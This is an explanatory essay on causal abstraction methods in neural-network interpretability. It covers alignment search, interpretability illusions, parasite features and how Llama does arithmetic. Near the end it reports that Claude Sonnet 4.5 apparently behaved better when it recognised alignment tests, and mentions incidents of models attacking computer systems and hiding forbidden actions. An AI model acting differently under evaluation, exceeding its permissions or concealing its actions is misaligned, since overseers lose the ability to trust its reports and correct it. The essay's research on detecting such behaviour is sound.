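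For language models, the researchers used a name-completion task. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name. Pythia models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, all reached an IIA of 100% with a non-linear map. The two largest also reached 100% after training. The two smallest, which never learned the task, scored somewhat lower after training than before.

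Maps needed less flexibility to fit the model well as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model started to get the names right at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was almost perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with its accuracy. The network evidently changes as it learns the task, but a single score from a powerful map doesn't reveal the change. Most other training runs of this model gave similar results, though in one of five runs the researchers found no good map even after the model had learned the task.

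### Why the maps worked on new data

The map in the proof is in effect a look-up table, so it should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. Yet all these scores come from test data that the researchers kept out of training. They leave the reason for this discrepancy as an open question.

The maps probably learned the tasks themselves. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so a flexible map can recover the input, work out whether two vectors are equal, and change the activations so that the network gives the required answer. Such a map will work on new inputs of the same kind because it contains a general rule. A good score on ordinary test data therefore shows that the map and the network together follow the rule, but not which of them supplies it.

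A harder test supports this explanation. In the main name-completion experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the random network. On the trained network it was still perfect, and a rotation also did reasonably well. Presumably the map for the random network had to learn which activations would produce each name, whereas a trained network can already copy a name from the text. The paper's discussion section mentions only the failure, but the success is just as important because it means the test distinguishes a trained network from a random one. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with rotations in their study of prices, where alignments transferred to new prompts in Alpaca but not in a random network.

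Training can also fail to find a map that exists. For the algorithm whose only variable is the first input, non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy on the pairs task, which is chance. A map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55% even on the training data. The map was apparently too small to store what the proof requires. In the trained network, inputs with the same two equality values have activations that lie very close together, and the map must separate them to match this algorithm.

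### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The obvious remedy is to permit only rotations or other linear maps. If R is a rotation and P keeps the swapped coordinates and sets the rest to zero, then the activations after a swap are

h* = h(b) + R⁻¹PR( h(s) − h(b) )

The result is always the base plus a fixed projection of the difference, so we cannot choose a separate destination for each mixture, and the proof no longer works.

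The justification for this remedy is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as directions. This hypothesis is weaker than the claim that single neurons carry the information, and stronger than the claim that any non-linear encoding is possible.

There is a good deal of evidence that networks represent variables linearly. Researchers have used linear methods to find variables for things such as arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and grammar. Geiger and colleagues say that they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Information that a weighted sum can extract also seems easy for later parts of a system to use. But most of this research assumed linearity from the start, so it shows that linear methods often find something but gives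 little evidence about what they miss.

The clearest counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks encoded a symbol's identity as a direction in the activations and its position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude, so no rotation could separate one position from another. Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. Researchers first reported that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly, but later work disputed this. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, but a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. Olah and Jermyn have pointed out that the hypothesis requires features to add and scale like vectors but allows a feature to have more than one dimension.

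Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may wrongly conclude that a network lacks a variable, while one who allows arbitrary maps can find almost any variable in almost any network. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. Causal abstraction can't easily test the linear hypothesis either, since each analysis has to assume an answer to it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linearity for the name-completion task because the scores of rotations followed the network's own performance, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task. Researchers had a similar argument for years over how powerful a probe should be, and didn't settle it.

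### Choosing maps by what they predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend the definition. They argue that if we know the map, we can control the network in the way the algorithm describes, changing one variable while leaving the others alone. That seems to be enough for explaining one fixed behaviour of one network at one moment.

Researchers almost never want to explain a network's behaviour only on a fixed set of known inputs. They see a small sample of its behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, and they may also want to predict how further training will change it. A task such as "summarise this text" is also open-ended, so no list of examples defines it. An explanation will help with new cases only if its variables correspond to something in the way the network itself works. If the map between the causal model and the network had to be tailored to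 each known input, it offers no guidance about new ones.

Which maps to permit is then partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks, brains and tasks. Linear maps have some support by this standard. In the study of out-of-distribution behaviour mentioned earlier, variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to another currency.

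I think this is the best available answer to the dilemma, but it needs a control. A map can generalise because the map itself has learned the rule, as the random networks show. The new inputs must therefore differ from the training data in ways the map could not have learned to handle, as new names do. The same procedure should also fail on a random network. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps in the theorem are very hard to find, since reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the first-input algorithm, but the other algorithms for the pairs task were easy to fit, so we can't rely on difficulty to rule out bad maps.

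### Many explanations of a tiny network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, didn't use rotations at all. They assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, in networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. More than one formula does this, for example:

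- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to assign the variables to neurons with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

They also tried the reverse strategy of first finding a part of the network that does the task on its own (a circuit) and then interpreting its neurons. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

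Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these counts, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

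These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it. But if one layer computes a value and the next passes it on, both layers hold that value, so explanations that place it in different layers can both be true. The tasks are also extremely small. Apart from noise, the "exclusive or" network has only four inputs, so there are few tests that a wrong hypothesis could fail. With more inputs, interventions can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, as they did for the order in which GPT-2 small adds three numbers. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms can both fit perfectly. As Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who expects this to stop in large models has to show why.

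The paper discusses several responses to finding many explanations that fit the same network. One is to accept them all, as long as each helps to predict or control the network. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in the paper's experiments this did not narrow the choice to one. A third is to use a stricter test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) covers only part of causal abstraction, which also requires researchers to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

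Recent theoretical work treats non-uniqueness as normal in this framework. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist between the same two causal models, and uses the networks' representations to compare circuits. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact transformation guarantees matching effects but doesn't determine where each variable is in the network. A constructive abstraction assigns each variable a location, but the small networks show that several assignments can pass the same test.

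### Dormant pathways

A rotation can also make a network appear to have a variable that it doesn't have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this illusion can arise when researchers swap a single direction in a network's activations. It requires one direction that differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, and a second, dormant direction that would affect the output but doesn't vary between the inputs.

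Suppose that neuron u is 1 for men and −1 for women, and nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron w strongly affects the answer but is 0 for every biography. Swapping u alone does nothing, and neither does swapping w alone. Now swap the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2, with a woman as the base and a man as the source:

- The base has (u, w) = (−1, 0) and the source has (1, 0).
- Along the chosen direction, the base has the value −1/√2 and the source has 1/√2, a difference of √2.
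- Adding √2 times the direction to the base gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The swap changes the answer because it switches on w, which is otherwise inactive on these inputs. The gender signal we swapped normally has no effect on the answer, so the change does not show that we have found the network's gender variable, although it appears to.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 (Geiger co-wrote both papers). As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply in *Parasite Features*, a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't by itself make an intervention misleading. For example, the output of the "and" network with its 20-degree rotation depends only on h₁ + h₂, so moving along (1, −1) has no effect. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 moves the neurons by (0.94, 0.34), which is 0.64 × (1, 1) + 0.30 × (1, −1). The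 (1, −1) part makes up nearly a third of the sum of the two coefficients, and it is part of how the network represents the input even though it doesn't affect the output.

 The movement along (1, −1) is part of a correct intervention, not a sign of an illusion.

Méloux and colleagues report a second argument from the reply, that explanations found with DAS still let researchers predict and control the network, whatever pathway an intervention uses. This is a fair defence of DAS as a tool for control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network does when nobody intervenes. In the example with u and w, the network doesn't use gender at all.

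### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem that doesn't need a dormant direction. It combines a direction that separates the inputs by some property with another that steers the output. The network can use both regularly, but they are unrelated in its normal computation. The paper proves that if the inputs form tight enough groups along the first direction, some invertible linear map links it to the second well enough to pass every interchange test. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

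A causal model can fit a network well even if the network doesn't run it. One experiment demonstrated this with an invented rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Neither English speakers nor Pythia-1B follow this rule. But with a small linear map on two coordinates added to the usual rotation, swapping the supposed variable reliably changed the verb. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

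Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, so they also tested a plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gives 27 + 64 = 91, which involves a carry. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't do this reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could. A more flexible map might therefore have made Dalton's failed search for the carry succeed, without showing that the network uses one.

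The researchers moved the activations across the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. For grammatical number (singular or plural), which is a genuine variable, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produces its own verb form. For the carry, both groups of sums lay in a neutral region where the answer stayed the same, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that added or subtracted ten. Removing both dimensions from the network lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also link the carry to changes other than ten, which would make little sense if the map had found the network's own carry variable.

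The evidence is strong but not conclusive, since networks can sometimes compensate for a removed part. The definition also depends on the two directions being causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this but no exact test. In the gender example, we know from English grammar that the directions are unrelated. A carry and a change of ten are related in arithmetic, so in that example the conclusion depends on experiments on this particular network.

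## Why the high-level model is usually unavailable, and whether it is needed

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can look for the variables of a high-level model M in a network, but somebody has to write M down first. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, describe the usual practice: an expert proposes a model of how the network might solve a task, then tests whether the network implements it. The argument that this practice can't take interpretability very far has five premises:

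1. To search for M's variables, a researcher must know what they are, which values they take and how they produce the answer.
2. This knowledge comes from somebody who understands the task.
3. For many tasks that networks perform, nobody has that understanding.
4. Even when people understand a task, a network may perform it in some other way.
5. Researchers who make do with concepts they can label will mostly find concepts that are easy to label.

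If all of these are true, researchers usually don't have M when they begin, and the models they test are a biased sample of the possible ones.

### What a search needs in advance

DAS needs all three kinds of knowledge because M supplies the label for every swap. Other methods need less. A probe for gender needs gender labels but no rule for how gender affects the answer. Activation patching can show that a component matters even if the researcher doesn't know what it represents. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a network without M, but they need M to test whether the network implements it.

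Saulus and colleagues point out that we can propose a procedure for two-digit addition because we have mastered it ourselves. They contrast this with a network that predicts how proteins fold. Biologists know the input (a sequence of amino acids) and the correct kind of output (a three-dimensional shape), which they can check by experiment. But nobody has a short list of variables that connects the sequence to the shape. The physics of folding doesn't supply one, since a network that learned from known structures needn't simulate the motion of atoms.

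Most behaviours fall between addition and protein folding in how easily we can guess a high-level model. It is easy to guess that a language model's refusals depend on how harmful a request seems, but harder to say whether the user's stated profession also matters, or how the two combine. A partial guess can be enough to start with, as it was for the formula (A and B) or C, but that formula had only three inputs and the researchers had trained the network on it themselves. A language model could make it easier to propose candidates, but each one would still have to be tested on the network.

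### Subtraction by a bag of heuristics

Schoolbook arithmetic is about as well understood as a task can be. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic, without assuming the schoolbook method or any other. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and the researchers used only those that a model answered correctly. Their main analysis, of the smaller Llama, went as follows:

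1. They replaced one component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probability moved from 158 towards 38. A few attention heads mattered, which copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. So did most of the MLP layers, the layers of neurons that process each position separately.
2. They held everything outside this circuit at its average value and checked that the circuit still favoured the right answer.
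3. They trained probes for the answer. These worked well only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32, so the later MLP layers evidently produce the answer.
4. They patched individual neurons in those layers and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.
5. They plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.

Many of the plots had simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It can't pick out 158 by itself, but several such neurons together can. Suppose one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158 has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", because the rules are independent and their order doesn't matter.

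An algorithm matched a neuron to a type of heuristic if the prompts that most activated the neuron had an overlap of more than 0.6 with the prompts the heuristic should cover. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. The researchers also disabled the neurons for one heuristic at a time and compared the effect on prompts that heuristic covers with the effect on other prompts. They conclude that the heuristics together explain most of the models' accuracy from early in training.

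The circuit's faithfulness score of 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds. With NL for the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, faithfulness is

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component is at its average. A circuit that ranks the correct answer a close second can therefore score almost 1, so 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. The heuristic types also came from looking at the neurons' patterns, which makes a high rate of classification less surprising.

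Still, it would be very hard to arrive at this description just by thinking about subtraction. Someone could turn the bag of heuristics into a high-level model, with a variable for each rule, but only after looking at the neurons. The description also fits Dalton's failure to find a carry in Olmo-3 and the crude cues that seem to guide language models when they compare quantities.

### Six months after August

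More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses an orderly algorithm, though not the expected one, to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" An expert would probably propose addition on a clock face with twelve positions, where moving six places from August leads directly to February. This was reasonable to expect because language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, and small transformers that learn modular addition use periodic representations that fit such a circle.

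But the same answer can come from ordinary addition:

- S = 6 + 8 = 14, because August is the eighth month
- the answer is S mod 12 = 2, which is February

Feucht and colleagues ran DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. In each case, they could swap the two inputs with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP at layer 18. After that MLP, accuracy fell (by about 80 points for the input month), while swaps of the output month reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. This perfect IIA is equally good evidence that layer 18 produces a month and that it produces the sum S, because putting 14 in place of another sum also changes the final answer to February.

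To tell them apart, the researchers moved activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 rather than 2. Across the months prompts, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Copying activations the other way, from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, made the model answer "February". This worked at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. On the months task, it worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

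The activations represent S by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, a number n is at the point

(sin(2πn/T), cos(2πn/T))

which is n/T of the way round. Probes could recover circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 is in the same place as 4 and 24. With period 12 it would be in the same place as 2, but the model does the sum on the circles of base-10 arithmetic. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 coincide on every circle, which fits the odd answers that were too large by 100.

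To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues used probes trained only on addition to change S in the other tasks. Changing S from 7 to 6 in "four months after March" should give June instead of July, and across the tasks the answers shifted towards their targets. However, the intervention had to be ten times the normal strength, so later layers may also draw on other information. The researchers traced the addition in all the tasks to the same 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer.

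Nikankin and colleagues say that language models don't use a robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Feucht and colleagues describe something very like one in a closely related model. The disagreement may be partly about the level of description. A neuron that responds to the last digit of a sum is a heuristic when considered alone, but part of an addition procedure when considered with the other 27. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, which answered without written reasoning, so current systems may not do arithmetic in either way. But the argument depends only on an expert's first guess being wrong, which it would have been in both cases.

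### Concepts without a label

When M is unavailable, researchers can still look for concepts with obvious labels, but this has a known bias, which Joshi and colleagues call the streetlight effect, after the man who searches for his keys under a lamp because that is where he can see. They raise it against a proposal to define interpretability by the transformations that people find meaningful, but it applies equally to lists of labelled concepts. For example, gender and occupation are easy to label in a biography, but a network might respond instead to a pattern of phrasing that has no name and no annotator would think to mark.

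Some useful concepts lack names. Joshi and colleagues suggest that interpretability may sometimes need new words, and cite work by Schut and others in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a network. Joshi and colleagues also compare the problem to finding which of two iron filings is magnetised, which can be done with a magnet but not by looking at the filings or weighing them.

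The mediation condition can reveal that z is incomplete even if nobody can name what is missing. But it does not reveal this if the missing concept varies along with a labelled one. If biographies of women are consistently phrased differently from those of men, a variable labelled "gender" will satisfy the condition even if the network responds only to the phrasing.

### Why look inside if M is known?

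If an expert does have a correct M, examining the network might seem pointless, because M already predicts the network's answers.

The objection rests on confusing a model of the task with a model of the network. Clock arithmetic is a perfect model of the months task, but it doesn't predict Llama's mistakes. For offsets of up to twelve months, Llama gets 82% of the questions right, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the year. The account based on S explains this pattern, because on those questions the sum is above 12 and must still be converted into a month. It also explains some failures on longer offsets. For example, "Twenty months after October" should give S = 30 and then June. When the researchers copied activations from months questions that Llama got wrong into an addition prompt, Llama gave the correct sum in 63% of the tests, so it had often added correctly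 and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

Even a high-level model that reproduces the network's mistakes can fail on new inputs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) motivates its approach with a worrying example from safety testing. When the AI company Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. The results fitted both the hypothesis that Claude behaves well and the hypothesis that it behaves well when it recognises a test. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

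The objection holds for some uses of M. If an employer only wants to know whether a hiring model's answers differ between men and women on a fixed set of applications, the answers are enough. But only evidence from inside the network can show that M describes how the network reaches its answers. Such evidence gives some reason to trust M on applications nobody has tried.

### Borrowing the model that generated the data

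Another possible source of M is the process that produced the training text. If a few hidden variables determined what people wrote, a network that predicts the text might have to represent them.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, tested this idea in a setting where they knew the process exactly. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on programs for a robot in an 8 × 8 grid world. Each program had 6 to 10 actions, drawn from five: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The training text contained the initial grid, the final grid and the actions, but not the grids in between, which are the hidden variables. Knowing these would help predict the next action. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position before the last action, that action is probably "move".

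A probe that can predict the intermediate grids from the activations might have learned to compute them itself. Jin and Rinard therefore compare the real rules, M, with alternative rules, M′, that give different intermediate grids. In one of their examples, "put marker" makes the robot jump to a random place, and "turn right" makes it return, put down the marker and then turn. Both sets of rules give the same grid after the two actions, but different grids after the first.

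Let acc(A, B) be a probe's accuracy when the language model learned from text that follows rules A and the probe has to predict grids that follow rules B. The network's contribution to the probe's success is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring the second term directly would mean training another language model on text from M′. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing an M′ that is no harder for a probe than M, in the sense that

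- acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)
- acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

If the probe then does better on the real grids than on the alternative ones, we have acc(M, M) > acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), so the network's contribution is positive. The experiment needs two probes but only one language model. It gave evidence that the model had learned to represent the intermediate grids and that these representations generalised to new sequences of actions.

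This answers the old worry that a probe may itself compute the information it seems to find in the activations, but it isn't evidence that the grids mediate the model's behaviour. The analysis measures the probe's accuracy rather than the model's next word, and the imagined intervention changes the training text rather than the activations. A positive result therefore shows only that hidden facts about the text affected what a probe can decode from the network.

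The variables that produced some data need not mediate a network's response to it. To produce a handwritten digit, a person decides what to write and moves a pen, and a scanner records the ink. A classifier works in the other direction, from pixels to a label, and can do so without any variable for the pen or the hand. Similarly, sentences about months reflect a calendar that repeats every twelve months, but Llama adds in base 10. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between the causal structure that a neural network induces and the structure of the phenomenon the network is about.

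The process that generates ordinary text is also unknown. Jin and Rinard chose a programming language because its rules are exact, and they acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to properties such as parts of speech, because it is unclear what text would look like if "dog" were a different part of speech. A model of the data is therefore best used as a source of hypotheses, and building one requires an expert on the text rather than on the task.

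### Deciding what the variables are

Wherever M comes from, someone has to choose its variables, because causal methods start from variables that are already well defined. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has argued that "does obesity cause death?" has no clear answer until we say how people would come to lose or gain weight, because exercise, surgery and illness may have different effects. The effect of total cholesterol was likewise unclear without saying how the total would change.

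The variable G in the income example has this weakness, because "gender" could reasonably mean the pronouns in a biography or the gender that a reader would infer from the whole text. The two definitions differ for a biography that avoids pronouns but mentions a women's college. They would therefore label some swaps differently, and DAS might then find different directions.

Methods that learn features without labels still depend on human choices. Joshi and colleagues note that supervision enters through the variation a method is designed to exploit and through how people interpret its results. For example, people select the training data and decide to look for sparse features.

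The choice is only partly subjective. Once G is defined, whether swapping it changes the answer for accountants is a matter of fact. But the researcher decides which questions to test, and hypotheses that nobody formulated stay untested. This is a good reason to publish, along with the code, a description of each variable in ordinary language, the instructions for labelling it, and a sample of labelled cases that people have checked, including those they disagreed about. Others can then dispute a definition, change it and rerun the experiment.

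Language models make this easier, since a model can label thousands of texts from a written definition and anyone can repeat the process with the same model. But different models can disagree about the labels, as they did in Joshi and colleagues' audit.

### Whether useful proxies are enough

Because M is so hard to obtain, some researchers have stopped trying to explain networks completely. Nanda and colleagues report that their team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now works on problems directly relevant to safety. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal. They consider a proxy task good if success on it should make you believe you are closer to that goal. They also recommend trying the simplest method first.

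Much of the team's case rests on its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. The autoencoders came to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew what this improvement meant, because some error always remained and there was no way to tell how much was acceptable. The team learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, it predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that this was largely false.

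Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion depends on what it was supposed to avoid. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that predict success on the proxy but failure on the goal. They list cases where local success did not generalize: edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors that lose their calibration on new kinds of text, and probes that fail when the data changes. They count the failure of classifiers based on sparse autoencoders as another such case, and a predictable one, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new data.

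In the Sonnet 4.5 result, the steering vector may have stopped the model from recognising tests and so revealed how it behaves otherwise, or it may have disrupted the model and made all kinds of bad behaviour more likely. Either could explain the rise in the rate from 0% to 8%, but only the first would make 8% a better estimate of behaviour outside the tests. One way to distinguish these explanations is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much. That experiment requires a hypothesis about one variable, whether the model recognises a test, but not a complete M.

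So the reply is correct, but it requires less than a full high-level model. Nanda and colleagues' own criterion requires much the same thing, since success shouldn't change anyone's mind while an obvious rival explanation remains. Joshi and colleagues also accept that the amount of detail needed depends on the purpose. Classifying inputs may only require knowing the activations up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. Steering may only require the subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating that element.

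Other critics doubt that work focused on proxies will keep serving its original goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of direction, warns that, by Goodhart's law, a proxy is more likely to drift away from the goal the harder people optimise it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that metrics crowd out understanding altogether. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation even though nobody has labelled either. But the critic objects that we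 can't trace which part of the activation led to a description, and that descriptions can contain fabricated details. Like a probe, even an accurate description wouldn't show whether the network uses gender.

Researchers also disagree about whether the ambitious aim has failed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If this holds widely, researchers could get candidate variables from the network without first understanding the task. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine, as the two accounts of arithmetic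 in Llama show.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also become more pragmatic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, and now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in the context drove its decision. The second question is about mediating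 variables, and the investigators have to answer it without being given M.

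## Learning the mediating variables without the high-level model

Goyal and colleagues replace the high-level model M with two weaker assumptions about it. They train an encoder τ on the network's activations g(x) for a set of inputs and the behaviour class c of each input, hoping that its output, ẑ = τ(g(x)), will match the mediating variables z. A researcher using this method doesn't have to know what those variables are or how they determine the class.

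Whether training can achieve this depends on identifiability. A method identifies the true variables if, given enough data, it provably recovers them up to harmless differences, usually order and scale. Gender could be coordinate 1 or coordinate 2, and could run from −1 to 1 or from −10 to 10, but no coordinate may blend gender with occupation. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a method without this property can also return different coordinates from one training run to the next.

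### Why accurate predictions don't fix the axes

In the income example, let z₁ be gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and let z₂ be the occupation level (1 for high, 0 for middle, −1 for low). Suppose that each behaviour class has a score w·z, with these weights:

| Class | Weight on gender | Weight on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 1: high income | 0 | 4 |
| 2: middle income, man | 2 | 0 |
| 3: middle income, woman | −2 | 0 |
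| 4: low income | 0 | −4 |

The probability of a class is its exponentiated score divided by the sum over all classes:

p(c | z) = exp(w_c·z) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·z)

A male accountant has z = (1, 0), so the four scores are 0, 2, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39, 0.14 and 1, so the probability of class 2 is 7.39/9.52 = 0.78.

Now take any invertible matrix A, replace every z by Az, and replace every w by (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The scores stay the same, because

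((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Az) = wᵀA⁻¹Az = w·z

For example, A might turn gender and occupation into the blends z₂ + z₁ and z₂ − z₁. The accountant moves to (1, −1) and the weights for class 2 become (1, −1), which again gives a score of 2. All the other scores also stay the same, so the probability is still 0.78. An encoder that returns these blends predicts the behaviour exactly as well as one that returns gender and occupation, and more data won't distinguish the two encoders.

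The problem is worse without the linear scores, because infinitely many non-linear representations can fit the same data. Choosing the axes therefore requires a criterion beyond predictive accuracy.

### Variables that separate two classes

Goyal and colleagues first assume that class probabilities have the form above, for some unknown weights. They call this a logit-linear relation. They take the idea from a language model's final layer, which turns activations into word scores in the same way, and extend it from words to behaviour classes.

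The other assumption concerns what they call causal differentiating concepts. A variable is the causal differentiating concept between class k and class l if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: for some input in class k and some input in class l, copying this variable's value from the class l input into the class k input changes the class to l.
- Necessity: copying any other single variable never does so, whichever two inputs we choose.

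The copying takes place in M, not in the network. Gender is the causal differentiating concept between a man and a woman who are both accountants, because swapping their occupation levels changes nothing. Occupation is the concept between high and low earners. It is also the concept between high earners and men with middle incomes, because moving a high-earning man to a middle-income job puts him in class 2, while changing a high earner's gender does not change the class.

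The assumption is that every mediating variable is the causal differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes, meaning that changing the variable alone can change the class from one to the other. The income example satisfies this assumption, though for gender the only such pair is classes 2 and 3.

Some very simple tasks do not satisfy this condition. In the pairs task, the classes are "same" and "different", and changing either B₁ or B₂ switches between them, so neither variable is necessary. The "and" network has the same problem, because changing either input from 1 to 0 turns "true" into "false". A researcher who used the obvious behaviour classes for these tasks would have no guarantee of finding the variables.

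### Two losses and what they guarantee

The method combines two losses. The prediction loss is

L_pred = −Σᵢ log p̂(cᵢ | τ(g(xᵢ)))

where p̂ is a logit-linear classifier that trains together with the encoder. Because ẑ has far fewer dimensions than g(x), this loss also encourages the encoder to drop information that doesn't help to predict the class.

For the shift loss, the learner guesses a vector δ̂ₖₗ for each pair of classes, with a non-zero value in only one coordinate. It then looks for two inputs whose representations differ by that vector:

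L_shift = min over i, j of ‖τ(g(xₗⱼ)) − τ(g(xₖᵢ)) − δ̂ₖₗ‖²

Here xₖᵢ belongs to class k and xₗⱼ to class l. Nobody has to write matched texts, such as two biographies that differ only in gender, because the minimum selects inputs that already match well. In practice, the researchers took an input from one class, sampled five from the other, and used the closest match. Together, the guessed vectors must also cover all the coordinates. Otherwise the encoder could account for every change of class with one coordinate.

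The first theorem is about the prediction loss alone. If the logit-linear assumption holds, minimising this loss recovers z up to an affine map, ẑ = Az + b. The proof is short:

1. At the minimum, the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones.
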